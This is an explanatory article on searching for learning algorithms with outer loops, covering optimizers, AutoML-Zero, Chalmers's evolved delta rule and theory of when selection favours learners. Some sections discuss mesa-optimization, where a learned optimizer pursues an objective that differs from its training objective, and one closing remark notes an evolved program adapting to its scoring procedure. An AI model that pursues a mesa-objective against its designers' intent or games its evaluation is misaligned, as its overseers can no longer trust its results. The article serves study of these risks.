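# Outer-loop program search that rediscovers learning algorithms

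## The outer loop that searches and the inner loop that learns

A learning algorithm changes a model in response to data so that the model gets better at some task. People invented nearly all the learning algorithms in wide use, but a smaller line of research uses computers to invent them. An outer process generates candidate algorithms, runs each on some tasks, and keeps the ones that learn well. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) dates the idea to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed neural networks that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them. Some later searches have found algorithms that people had already published, which is called rediscovery.

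The research also interests people who work on AI safety. Ordinary training is itself a search through many possible programs, and they worry that it could find one that pursues its own objective. If an outer search readily produces inner learners, that worry gains some support, though how much depends on what the designers built into the search.

### Weights, loss and update rules

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Google's beginner lesson *Linear regression* uses data from seven cars to predict a car's miles per gallon from how heavy it is. Without the line's intercept, the model has a single weight, w, and predicts w·x, where x is the car's heaviness in thousands of pounds. The loss measures how wrong the model is, in this case as the average of the squared errors. When w is zero, every prediction is zero and the loss is 303.7.

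The gradient, g, is the slope of the loss as the weight changes. At w = 0 it is −119.7, so raising w will lower the loss. Gradient descent takes a small step against the slope:

w ← w − α·g

The factor α is the learning rate, also called the step size (Weissmann, 2026, *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*). With α = 0.01, the new weight is 0 − 0.01 × (−119.7), or about 1.20, and the loss drops to about 180. Further steps move w towards 4.48, where the loss reaches its minimum of 35.3. If α is above roughly 0.075, each step on these seven cars overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it began, so the loss grows.

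A large neural network works the same way with billions of weights, and its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at a time, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

The line w ← w − α·g is an update rule: it turns experience into a change in the learner. Other rules use the same gradient differently. Momentum, which *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) credits to work by Polyak in 1964, keeps a decaying sum of past steps. In the form that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write out, it is

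m ← β·m + α·g, then w ← w − m

with β often set to 0.9. Where successive gradients agree, the steps get longer. Where they keep changing sign, they partly cancel.

Adam, the work of Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, also adjusts the size of the step for each weight separately:

w ← w − α·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ is a running average of the gradient and v̂ is a running average of its square, both corrected for having started at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient were ten times larger, the top and bottom of the fraction would grow together, so the step would hardly change. On the first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the absolute value of g, so the weight in the car example would move by almost exactly α (0.001 in the default setting of Kingma and Ba), however steep the slope. α also roughly limits how far a weight can move in each later step.

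AdamW adds weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero:

w ← w − α·λ·w − α·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

An earlier way to get a similar pull was to add a penalty on large weights to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that this works poorly in Adam because the penalty's gradient is also divided by √v̂, so weights with large gradients shrink too little. Moving the decay outside the fraction reduced test error by a relative 15% on their image tasks. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), AdamW is now the default in many deep learning frameworks, which makes it the natural baseline for newly discovered rules.

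### Two loops

Suppose an outer loop must choose the update rule for the cars, either plain gradient descent or momentum with β = 0.9. It runs each rule for ten steps from w = 0 with α = 0.01 and compares the final losses. Gradient descent ends at 35.9, close to the best possible. Momentum builds up too much speed, overshoots the bottom, and ends at 85.0, so the outer loop keeps gradient descent.

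If the same cars are recorded in tens of thousands of pounds, the outer loop picks momentum instead. The starting slope is now a tenth as steep, and the best weight is ten times as far away. After ten steps, gradient descent still has a loss of 290, while momentum has reached 249. An outer loop that averaged over both versions would narrowly pick gradient descent, with an average loss of 163 against 167. So the rule that wins depends on the tasks and on the number of steps the outer loop allows, and neither rule is better in general.

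Each ten-step run is an inner loop: one learning algorithm at work on one task, changing its weights as it goes. The comparison between runs is the outer loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the line by what each loop ranges over, the inner one over the examples of a single task and the outer one over a set of tasks. Hospedales and colleagues put the two together in a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

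ω* = the ω that minimizes Σᵢ L_meta(θᵢ*(ω), validation data of task i)

where θᵢ*(ω) = the θ that minimizes L_task(θ, ω, training data of task i)

θ stands for the weights, and ω for everything about how to learn: a learning rate, a starting point, or a whole update rule. L_task is the loss that the inner loop works on, and L_meta is the outer loop's measure of the result. The second line is an idealization, since real inner loops stop after a set number of steps, as in the car example. Two details carry over to every system in this field. The outer loop judges a learner on data that it did not train on, which the toy comparison above skipped. And the inner loop depends on ω but cannot alter it while it runs.

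The tasks in the sum are only a sample of the tasks people hope to use the result on. Hospedales and colleagues say that knowledge gained on the search tasks fairly often fails to carry over to other tasks, especially when the search tasks are few. The two versions of the car data are a small example of this.

### Mutation, fitness and selection

An outer loop can try both programs when there are only two candidates, but the number of possible programs is unlimited, and many searches explore them by evolution. The search keeps a population of programs and gives each a fitness, a single number for how well it did on the tasks. Selection picks high-fitness programs to copy, and mutation randomly changes the copy, for example by adding a line, deleting a line or changing a constant. Some methods also use crossover, which *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) describes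 as swapping parts between two programs.

A mutation might change the learning rate of plain gradient descent from 0.01 to 0.1. On the cars data in thousands of pounds, the loss is then above seven million after ten steps. In tens of thousands of pounds it is 192, which is better than either of the earlier rules. Whether the mutated rule is kept and mutated further depends on how the fitness measure combines the two losses. The search needs no information about what a learning rate is or why a change helped.

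The most relevant variant here is regularized evolution, which *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) introduced to design neural networks. Each cycle draws a random sample from the population, takes the fittest member as the parent, mutates a copy, evaluates that copy, and adds it to the population. It then removes the oldest member, however fit it is. Older methods removed the worst member of the sample instead, so an early success could stay in the population for the whole experiment. Real and colleagues argue that removal by age makes the search explore more widely before it settles. The search is greedier when the sample is larger. With a sample of one, the parent is chosen at random and there is no selection for fitness.

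Evolution is one choice of outer loop. Designers can also use gradient descent or reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) if they can express the learning algorithm as numbers to tune.

### Meta-optimization and mesa-optimization

The vocabulary of the safety debate comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Good results alone don't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well, but it doesn't qualify because the person who designed it did the searching.

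A base optimizer searches through algorithms, and the criterion it uses is the base objective. In ordinary training, the base optimizer is gradient descent and the base objective is the loss or the reward. The learned algorithm it finds may be only a set of fixed responses. If the learned algorithm is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for below, as the counterpart of meta), and the criterion it uses to choose among its options is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training, not one that a programmer wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward in those mazes, so the difference between the two objectives only shows in a maze with blue doors.

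Meta-optimization differs from mesa-optimization in that its task is to produce a good optimizer. In the words of Hubinger and colleagues, "the task itself is optimization". Mesa-optimization can arise on any task, such as playing a game or predicting text, when the base optimizer finds a system that is itself an optimizer because internal search helps with the task. The outer loop that chose between gradient descent and momentum was doing meta-optimization, and it could hardly have returned anything other than an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues grant that such a product is a kind of learned optimizer, but not the kind that concerns them.

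Learning also differs from optimizing. A learner with its own update rule changes with experience, but it need not search through options or contain an objective. Gradient descent on the car data works on a loss that someone else supplied, and an even simpler rule could strengthen whatever response came before a reward without comparing any alternatives. A search that reliably produces inner learners would therefore make mesa-optimizers more plausible without yet having produced one.

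The worry draws on a comparison with biological evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. In some animals it has produced brains, which learn within a lifetime and plan towards goals. Yet people often pursue goals other than spreading their genes, and many decide to have no children. On this view, evolution is the base optimizer, the human brain is a mesa-optimizer, and the mesa-objective differs from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Others dispute how well it fits gradient descent, for example in the forum post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*.

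### How much of the learner the designers supply

Experiments on outer-loop search differ most in how much of the inner learner exists before the search begins. There are three arrangements.

In some systems, the designers write the training loop themselves and leave one function in it open. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which found the optimizer Lion, that function is a short program that takes the current weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two stores for past information, and returns a change to the weights. The loop computes the gradient and applies the change. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) uses a trained neural network as the function instead.

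*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) splits each candidate program into three functions, Setup, Predict and Learn, all of which may start out empty. The surrounding code calls Learn after every training example and passes it the correct answer. The available operations are arithmetic and the like, and none of them takes derivatives, so a program that uses a gradient has to compute it from these operations. The designers still decided that there would be a learning step and when it would run.

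Some outer loops reserve no separate step for learning. They adjust the weights of a recurrent network, which carries information forward in its internal activity from step to step, and then fix the weights, so any learning on a new task has to happen in that activity. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describe such networks improving at an unfamiliar task from reward alone. The learning procedure inside the network can differ sharply from the one that trained it, as *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes. Hubinger and colleagues judged in 2019 that this work came closest to producing mesa-optimizers. In RL², the designers still help by giving the network its past actions and rewards as inputs and keeping its memory from one episode to the next, which is everything an ordinary reinforcement learning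 algorithm would need.

One run that ends in gradient descent shows that a search can find it. The search's reliability depends on how often, across repeated runs with other tasks and random starts, selection on results alone produces a learner with its own update rule when a fixed solution might have scored as well. If the designers reserve a step for learning and pass in the gradient, a count of successes is weak evidence, because candidates that do nothing useful with the gradient score badly and die out. Such experiments can show which update rules a search tends to select, but hardly whether learning would have appeared unprompted. Learning is stronger evidence when it appears in AutoML-Zero, where a program can leave Learn empty and write good weights straight into Setup. A recurrent network can also rely on fixed behavior if its tasks are similar enough, but it is harder to tell whether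 the network is learning, because nobody can read an update rule off its activity as they can off a few lines of code.

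## Theory: when selection should favour a learner over a fixed solution

An outer loop that scores candidates only by results should favour learners only when programs that work out the answer score higher than programs with the answer built in. That depends largely on how varied the tasks are.

### Spreading selection over many tasks

Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so ten bits pick out about one candidate in a thousand. Suppose an outer search has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to its training steps, and the environment comes in N instances (different mazes, say), each of which needs a completely different policy. If the search spends everything on tuning fixed behavior, each instance gets P/N bits, because tuning for one maze does nothing for the next. It can also spend f(x) bits on building a learner that does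 x bits of selection itself, in whichever instance it faces, and put the remainder into tuning. Each instance then gets a total of

(P − f(x))/N + x

and the search should settle on the x that makes this largest. Only the first term shrinks as N grows, since the learner brings its x bits to every instance in full.

If P = 100 and f(x) = 10x, each bit of selection at run time takes ten bits to build, so the search can build at most x = 10. With five instances, the fixed solution gives each one 100/5 = 20 bits and the full learner gives 10, so the fixed solution is better. With twenty instances, the fixed solution gives only 5 bits and the learner still gives 10. The total per instance is 100/N + x·(1 − 10/N), because each extra bit in the learner adds one bit and removes 10/N bits of tuning. The two options therefore tie at N = 10. A larger budget doesn't change this tie point, because doubling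 P doubles the bits that each option gives.

More generally, the search should keep extending the learner as long as the next bit takes less than N to add. If that amount rises with x, a mix of learning and tuning can do best. With f(x) = x² and N = 4, for example, the best candidate has x = 2 and reaches 26 bits, compared with 25 for pure tuning.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote the model for mesa-optimizers, which search through options, but the same arithmetic applies to a learner that gets its x bits by trial and error. They conclude that training many narrow systems instead of one general one might make mesa-optimizers less likely. AutoML-Zero's designers ran it on one task and on many, which directly tests the effect of N. Later experiments measured how much diversity it takes for trained networks to become learners.

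The model is a toy, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, and its result depends on strong assumptions. If twenty mazes fall into five groups that share a solution, N is effectively 5 and the fixed solution is again better. N is also vague, because an environment can be divided into instances at several levels of detail. The model requires that f(x) not depend on N, which Hubinger and colleagues defend on the ground that an optimization algorithm looks much the same wherever it runs. They grant that this is only roughly true. If f(x) were N·x, the total would be P/N for every x and the learner would have no advantage at any level of diversity. The model also treats a bit of tuning and a bit of run-time selection as interchangeable, and assumes that the learner has enough computing power to deliver its x bits and that the search can find the best candidate.

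### Change between lives and steadiness within them

The budget model assumes that a learner can find out what it needs to know about its instance, an assumption evolutionary biologists have examined more closely. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarizes David Stephens's 1991 argument that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within a generation. If nothing changes between generations, selection can build in the right response, and offspring don't have to discover it. If conditions change too fast within a life, what an animal has learned is out of date before it can use it. In an outer-loop search, a new generation corresponds to a new task, and a life corresponds to one inner run.

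*Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) reports tests of when learning evolves in fruit flies, varying how reliable experience was and how fixed the best action was. Over 30 generations, the combination of the two determined whether learning evolved. In another experiment, either smells or colors were the reliable guide, and after 40 generations the flies learned better about whichever had been reliable.

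Change between generations may not be necessary, however. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, model animals with room for m responses in a world that offers every generation the same N_s kinds of stimulus. Each slot in memory holds either an inborn response, which is always correct, or a learned one, which the animal later forgets. Giving up one inborn response for a learning slot pays when

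P_L · (N_s − m + 1) · (π_L − π_U) > π_C − π_U

Here P_L is the chance of meeting the same stimulus twice in a row, and π_L, π_U and π_C are the payoffs of a learned, a random and a correct response. Suppose there are 20 slots, the payoffs are 5.5, 1 and 10, and the stimuli come in blocks of ten, with an even chance of a new block at each step. Selection then starts to favour learning at 53 stimuli. This resembles the budget argument, except that memory is scarce rather than selection. Conditions must still be steady within a lifetime, because a learned response is useless if its stimulus doesn't soon return.

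Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, find that the meaning of "change" differs markedly among biologists' models.

The length of a life matters too. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, give an agent T pulls on a slot machine with two arms. The safe arm always pays 0. The risky arm pays μ on average, with some noise, and each life gets a fresh μ from a bell curve centered on −1 with standard deviation σ. If the agent tries the risky arm n times and then commits to the arm that looks better, it can expect a total of

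−n + (T − n) · E[μ · p(μ̂ > 0)]

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after the trials and E is the average over lives. The first term is the cost of exploring and the second is what the agent gains from having explored.

In the easiest case, there is no noise and one pull reveals μ exactly. With σ = 1, the risky arm is better in 16% of lives, and exploring is worthwhile if a life lasts more than about 13 pulls. With σ = 0.5, the risky arm is better in only 2% of lives, and the threshold rises to about 237 pulls. Noise raises both thresholds. A fixed choice may therefore be the best design even when tasks differ and learning is possible. Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks of the RL² type on 400 versions of this problem. The networks explored in roughly the region where the formula predicts that exploring is worthwhile and always took the safe arm elsewhere. The boundary shifted with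 the length of life as predicted.

### Compression, running time and memory

A search that favours simple candidates can also favour a learner, even without diverse tasks. Most searches have this bias, through an explicit penalty, a limit on size, or the tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions. A route through a maze with a thousand left-or-right junctions takes a thousand bits to write down, whereas a program that can solve any maze is short and doesn't get longer as the maze grows. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think that strong enough pressure for brevity could produce a general maze solver from training on a single maze, where the budget model with N = 1 would normally predict a memorized route. Compression depends on structure in the task, so a classifier trained on random noise would gain little from it.

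They expect the pressure to be greater when the search sets the details indirectly. Genes must specify a brain in far less detail than its wiring contains, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly.

A penalty on running time favours a fixed solution. A maze solver has to work out a route on every run, while a stored route is ready at once, so a search that rewards speed will tend to do that work in advance. Hubinger and colleagues offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, that the smallest logic circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

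Memory helps because a system that can store intermediate results can spread a long computation over several steps.

### Whether small steps lead to a learner

The search may never find the best candidate. Gradient descent and evolution both work by small changes, so they can reach a learner only if scores rise more or less steadily along a path to it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it brings any benefit.

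The budget model can show this if we change f(x) to 60 + 4x, so that a learner needs 60 bits of machinery before it does anything. At N = 20, the full learner with x = 10 still scores 10 bits, compared with 5 for the fixed solution. A partial learner with x = 2 scores only 3.6, so a search that starts from the fixed solution and moves in small steps would reject it.

In *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn*, Risi, Stanley and colleagues (2009) observe that when neural networks are evolved, it is easier at first to raise fitness without evolving the ability to learn. The survey *Born to Learn* (2017) describes simulated robots in a T-shaped maze for which the intermediate steps toward learning scored lower than brittle solutions that did not learn. Novelty search, which rewards behavior for being new instead of successful, did significantly better in the experiments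 of Risi and colleagues. Evolution could therefore produce learners in that maze, but selecting on score was a poor way to find them.

Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, met a similar obstacle even though they supplied the learning rule themselves. Their simulated animals use small networks to judge food, and can spend part of their lives correcting four of the weights from prediction errors. These corrections don't help a random network, so the learning period could shrink to zero before the rest of the network was good enough to benefit from it. To prevent this, they fixed the period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations, which makes their results better evidence that selection can maintain learning than that it can start it. Once they let the period evolve, learning persisted under a broad range of conditions,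 but it often disappeared where environmental change was small and rare, and it survived less often when they cut lifespans from 500 steps to 50.

Gradient descent can get stuck as well. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on a version of the slot machine where learning was optimal by a narrow margin. The networks differed only in their random initialisation, yet some learned to explore and others never tried the risky arm. Far from the boundary where learning stops being optimal, all 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy.

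### Prediction and the Bayesian learner

A more general result exists for predictors, which see the next item whatever they predicted, unlike the slot-machine agent, which must pull an arm to learn about it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) considers a network with memory that predicts a sequence one item at a time. Each training episode picks a hidden source θ, such as a coin of unknown bias, resets the network's memory, and shows it a sequence from that source. The loss on each item is −log of the probability that the network gave to the item that came next. The outer loop adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over many episodes.

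The network never sees θ, so its prediction can depend only on the items so far. Among all the episodes that begin with the same items, a certain fraction continue with heads, and the average loss is lowest when the network's probability for heads equals that fraction. By the rules of probability, the fraction is

P(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) · P(next | θ, past)

This is the Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the possible sources, weighting each by its probability given the past. If all coin biases are equally likely, it gives heads a probability of (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which is 1/2 at the start and 4/5 after three heads in a row. A network that always answered 1/2 would lose one bit per toss. The Bayesian predictor loses 0.92 bits on average at the second toss, and less after that.

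Training therefore pushes the network to adapt its predictions to each coin using only its memory. If every coin in training were fair, the formula would always give 1/2 and a fixed answer would be optimal, so training still needs coins with different biases.

Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 memory cells on sequences of ten coin tosses. Its memory states formed a grid that closely resembled the one theory predicts, in which each point stands for a number of heads and a number of tails, regardless of their order.

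The proof assumes that the network can represent the Bayesian predictor, has enough memory, and is trained to the minimum of the loss. Ortega and colleagues call the last assumption very strong. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives much the same conditions and cites experiments in which both recurrent networks and transformers reached Bayesian performance. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) studies sources whose statistics change abruptly within a sequence.

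Meta-learning can arise without separately defined tasks. A network with a finite number of memory states, reading one endless stream, must return to some state again and again. Ortega and colleagues show that the stretches between these returns work like episodes from different sources, so training on a long enough window of the stream amounts to meta-training. They warn that designers can't easily control what such a network will learn to learn, and count this among the open problems of AI safety.

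### Learning behavior without a separate rule or objective

The Bayesian result determines the network's predictions but not how it computes them. In an episode of ten tosses, the network may have to predict after any of 1,023 histories. A table with 1,023 entries would make exactly the same predictions as a counter of heads and tails, which needs only 55 states. If there is an eleventh toss, the counter can still make a prediction, but the table has no entry for it.

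Ortega and colleagues write that meta-training with memory "also produces an update rule". This is true in a broad sense, because each observation changes the memory in a fixed way. But the same weights can carry both this rule and the predictions, and the proof doesn't require the two to be separable or the rule to work on longer sequences. Training also doesn't force the network to use the smallest set of states, and different random starts can produce different sets.

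The counter learns without optimizing, since it doesn't compare options or compute a score during an episode. Perfect Bayesian predictions are therefore not proof of an optimizer. The budget model can't show whether an optimizer is present either, because it assumes that the x bits come from internal search, and a simpler learning mechanism could also supply them.

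## Experiments that start from basic arithmetic: AutoML-Zero and its forerunners

In the budget model, an outer loop favours a learner once there are enough different tasks. Thirty years before AutoML-Zero, a much smaller experiment varied the number of tasks and measured what kind of learning rule resulted.

### Ten coefficients and the delta rule

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, evolved update rules for neural networks with one layer of weights. Each network had between two and seven inputs and a single output, a weighted sum of the inputs squeezed to lie between 0 and 1. The rule had to change each weight w using only four numbers: the weight itself, the input a on that connection, the network's output o, and the correct answer t. Chalmers allowed any rule of the form

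Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

A string of 35 bits set the coefficients. Five bits gave k₀, which could be zero or a power of two between 1/256 and 64, with either sign. Each of the other ten coefficients took three bits and could be 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4. That makes about 34 billion possible strings. One of them has k₀ = 4, k₈ = −2, k₉ = 2 and zeros elsewhere, which gives

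Δw = 8a(t − o)

This is the delta rule, which people had known for decades. The rule raises the weights on active inputs when the output is too low and lowers them when the output is too high. When the output is a plain weighted sum of the inputs, the rule is the same as gradient descent on the squared error.

Chalmers prepared 30 tasks that such a network can learn, such as detecting whether the fifth input is on, and drew 20 of them for each run. To score a rule on a task, he started a network with random weights, let the rule adjust them during ten passes through the examples, and measured the remaining error. A score of 50% is chance performance, and 100% is perfect learning. Each run had a population of 40 strings and usually lasted 1,000 generations, with crossover and a 1% chance of flipping each bit.

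The first random rules scored between 40% and 60%. The best rule from each of ten full runs scored between 79.2% and 98.3%, with an average of 92.3%. Two of the ten were the delta rule, though one had a step so small that it reached only 89.6% in the time allowed. Two more were close variants, including 8(a − 0.5)(t − o), which had the highest score. Chalmers estimated that about 20% of runs with similar settings found the delta rule.

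He then varied the number of tasks in the search and tested each winning rule on ten new tasks, averaging ten runs at each setting. With a single task, the winning rules scored 89.7% on that task but 53% on new ones. The gap shrank as he added tasks and was almost gone at about ten tasks. With 20 tasks, the scores were 92.3% on the search tasks and 91.9% on the new ones.

The budget model predicts this direction, although the alternative to a general learner was different here. The networks started from random weights, so evolution could not store a solution in them. With one task, it found a rule that changed the weights to suit only that task. Chalmers compares this to the development of an inborn ability. A rule can therefore change weights in response to data and still be nearly useless as a general learner.

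Chalmers himself raised the main objection to his experiment, that he had chosen a formula that could express the delta rule because he already knew the rule worked. He thought that evolving backpropagation this way would require either a very complicated encoding or one designed specifically to allow it. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient in a multilayer network, passes the error back from the output one layer at a time. Chalmers suggested using genetic programming, which evolves formulas as branching trees of operations, so that they could grow as needed.

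### Evolving the form of the rule

Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier had earlier tuned the numbers in a fixed learning-rule formula. In *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule* (1994), they let evolution choose the formula too. The best rule they found beat backpropagation on their set of tasks. It was similar to backpropagation but cubed the derivative, which is the slope of a neuron's response curve. With the usual S-shaped curve, this concentrates learning more on neurons whose output is near 0.5. Given the same input and error, ordinary backpropagation changes the weights of a neuron with output 0.9 by 36% as much as those of a neuron with output 0.5. Cubing the derivative reduces this to about 5%.

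Radi and Poli, in *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks*, object that the search had only the ingredients of backpropagation: the signal entering the connection, the error, and the derivative, which multiply to give the backpropagation update. They also note that the tests covered only one very specific problem. Their own search offered the weights and correct answers separately, and every output-layer rule they report contained the delta rule. For the hidden layers (those between input and output), though, they still supplied an error already passed back from the layer above.

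Later searches also fixed the type of network and searched for its learning rule. *Dynamical transitions in the evolution of learning algorithms by selection* covers programs that train a perceptron, another one-layer network, and *Evolving to learn* (2020) covers rules for networks of spiking neurons. *Backprop Evolution* (2018) reports variants of the backpropagation equation that worked as well as the original, and some that did better when training was short. It also notes that earlier changes to the equation had rarely helped in practice.

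### How AutoML-Zero runs a program

AutoML-Zero supplied neither a network nor a gradient. Its programs work on a small memory that holds single numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers). An instruction names an operation, the memory addresses it reads, and the address it writes to. Real and colleagues chose 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, including addition, sine, the larger of two numbers, multiplication of a matrix by a vector, and random draws. For one task, the surrounding code does the following:

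1. It fills the memory with zeros and runs Setup once.
2. For each training example, it writes the input into memory and runs Predict, which leaves its prediction at a fixed address. It then writes the correct answer into memory and runs Learn.
3. For each validation example, it runs only Predict and compares the prediction with the answer.

The memory persists throughout, so Predict can later use whatever Learn stores. The program's fitness is its median score over the tasks.

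The search is regularized evolution, usually with populations of 100 to 1,000 programs and samples of ten. Each child has a 90% chance of being mutated, in one of three ways. The first inserts or removes an instruction, with removal twice as likely to keep programs from growing needlessly. The second replaces every instruction in one of the three functions with random ones. The third changes one argument of an instruction, such as an address or a constant.

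Many mutations have no effect, for example when a new line writes to an address that nothing reads. The search therefore runs each program on ten training and ten validation examples and turns the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If an earlier program had the same fingerprint, the new one receives that program's score without a full evaluation, which makes the search about four times as fast. Stopping weak candidates early speeds it up by another factor of five. With these shortcuts and small tasks, each processor core could process 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

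A large experiment ran on hundreds or thousands of cores, each with its own population. Each core occasionally sent half of its programs to a central server and received a random selection from all the other cores, a process called migration.

### How rare the working programs are

To find out how hard this space is to search, Real and colleagues generated simple tasks in which the answer is a weighted sum of eight inputs, with different weights in each task. About one in ten million randomly written programs did better than a linear model trained by gradient descent. They repeated the experiment for tasks with an added constant (called affine), and for searches in which only Learn was missing. Their plot gives the following comparison with evolution.

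| What the search had to find | Share of random programs that work | Evolution's success rate, as a multiple of random search |
|---|---|---|
| Learn only, linear task | 1 in 10⁶ | 2.9 |
| Whole program, linear task | 1 in 10⁷ | 5.6 |
| Learn only, affine task | 1 in 10⁹ | 150 |
| Whole program, affine task | 1 in 10¹² | 23,000 |

These figures are for a much narrowed search space, which included only the operations that a known solution needs and gave each function the same length as in that solution. Working programs should be even rarer in the unrestricted space.

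Evolution's advantage grows as tasks get harder, which suggests that partly correct programs often score better than useless ones, so selection can build on them. This partly answers the worry that a learner brings no benefit until most of it is in place, at least for small learners and with these operations.

### One task and a hundred tasks

In the best-known experiment, a "teacher" network with random weights and one hidden layer produced the answers. The teacher multiplies the eight inputs by a matrix, sets any negative results to zero (ReLU), and takes a weighted sum. Random search found nothing that worked on this task.

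When Real and colleagues scored programs on a single task, evolution found the teacher's formula and hard-coded the teacher's weights. When they used many tasks (up to 100), each with a different teacher, no single set of weights could fit them all, and evolution found the same formula together with code that learns the weights by backpropagation.

In ordinary notation, with x for the input and y for the correct answer, Setup fills a matrix W with random numbers very close to zero, fills a vector u with small random numbers, and sets a learning rate α of 4.1. Predict has three lines:

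- z = W·x, the first layer's weighted sums
- h = max(0, z), the activations of the hidden neurons
- ŷ = u·h, the prediction

Learn has eight:

1. s = 1 for each hidden neuron with a positive z, and 0 for the others
2. e = y − ŷ, the error
3. r = α·e, the error scaled by the learning rate
4. d = r·s, the scaled error, kept only for the active neurons
5. q = d·u, entry by entry, each neuron's share of the error
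6. G = the table of products of every entry of q with every entry of x
7. W ← W + G
8. u ← u + d

The program was given no loss function, so the search had to discover that the difference between answer and prediction, computed in line 2, is useful. Lines 4 to 7 change the first layer exactly as gradient descent on half the squared error would. Line 5 sends the error back through the output weights u, which is the backward pass that gives backpropagation its name.

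Line 8 only approximates gradient descent. The gradient for an output weight is proportional to the activation of its neuron, so the correct change is α·e·h, but the program uses the step function s in place of h. Suppose two active neurons have activations of 0.2 and 3, the error is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. Gradient descent would change their output weights by 0.01 and 0.15, whereas the program changes both by 0.05. The signs are always correct because an active neuron has a positive activation, so a small enough step still reduces the error on that example.

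Real and colleagues restricted this search heavily. Setup and Predict could each use three operations and Learn could use eight, all taken from a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. Setup was fixed at 21 instructions, Predict at 3 and Learn at 9. An exact version of Learn takes nine lines, one more than the version above, so the fixed length matched the textbook answer exactly. The teachers were also two-layer networks, so the data favoured that kind of model. Real and colleagues acknowledge that both choices bias the result towards known algorithms.

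AutoML-Zero also reports that the backpropagation program came from a single experiment, run across a thousand processes. A quarter of the processes evaluated each program on 100 tasks, and the rest used 22, 5 or 1. The experiment shows that selection can produce backpropagation from these operations, but one experiment can't give a success rate. It also doesn't show how many tasks are needed before selection favors programs that learn over programs that solve particular tasks, a number Chalmers had estimated for his much simpler networks.

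### The less restricted search on images

For the next experiment, Real and colleagues allowed 58 operations in both Predict and Learn, let the functions vary in length, and started from empty programs. Each task was to tell apart two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. To reduce computation, they used a random matrix to compress each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. They searched on 36 of the 45 possible pairs of classes and kept the other nine for choosing among the resulting programs. For variety, half of the 10,000 processes worked on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST instead.

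The order of events in one run fits the idea that selection can reach a learner in small steps. According to Real and colleagues, linear models with hard-coded weights appeared first. Gradient descent came later, in a flawed form that evolution soon repaired. One intermediate program from such a run, printed by Real and colleagues, changes its weights by

Δw = x·(y − p/1.3)

where p is the prediction. Apart from the division by 1.3, this is the delta rule that Chalmers obtained, but this time the search had not been confined to a formula with ten coefficients.

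In 13 of 20 runs, the final program did better on the held-out pairs than a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. Real and colleagues retuned the best program's constants for full-size images. For comparison, they tuned two hand-designed models, using as much computing as had gone into both discovering and tuning the evolved program. On new test images, the evolved program was 84.06% accurate, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear model. It also came first on tasks from three other image collections. On street-view house numbers, for example, it scored 88.12%, compared with 85.14% for the network and 59.58% for the linear model.

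The program adds random noise to the input and bases its prediction on products of pairs of inputs. It computes the gradient correctly, then rescales it to a fixed length so that only the direction matters. For validation, it uses the sum of all its weight matrices from training, which gives the same classifications as their average would. Researchers had already published versions of all these techniques.

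The last technique depends on how the surrounding code calls the program's functions. Predict ends by replacing the working weights with the accumulated sum, and Learn restores the working weights. Validation never calls Learn, so the sum stays in place. Evolution therefore adapted the program to the scoring procedure as well as to the images.

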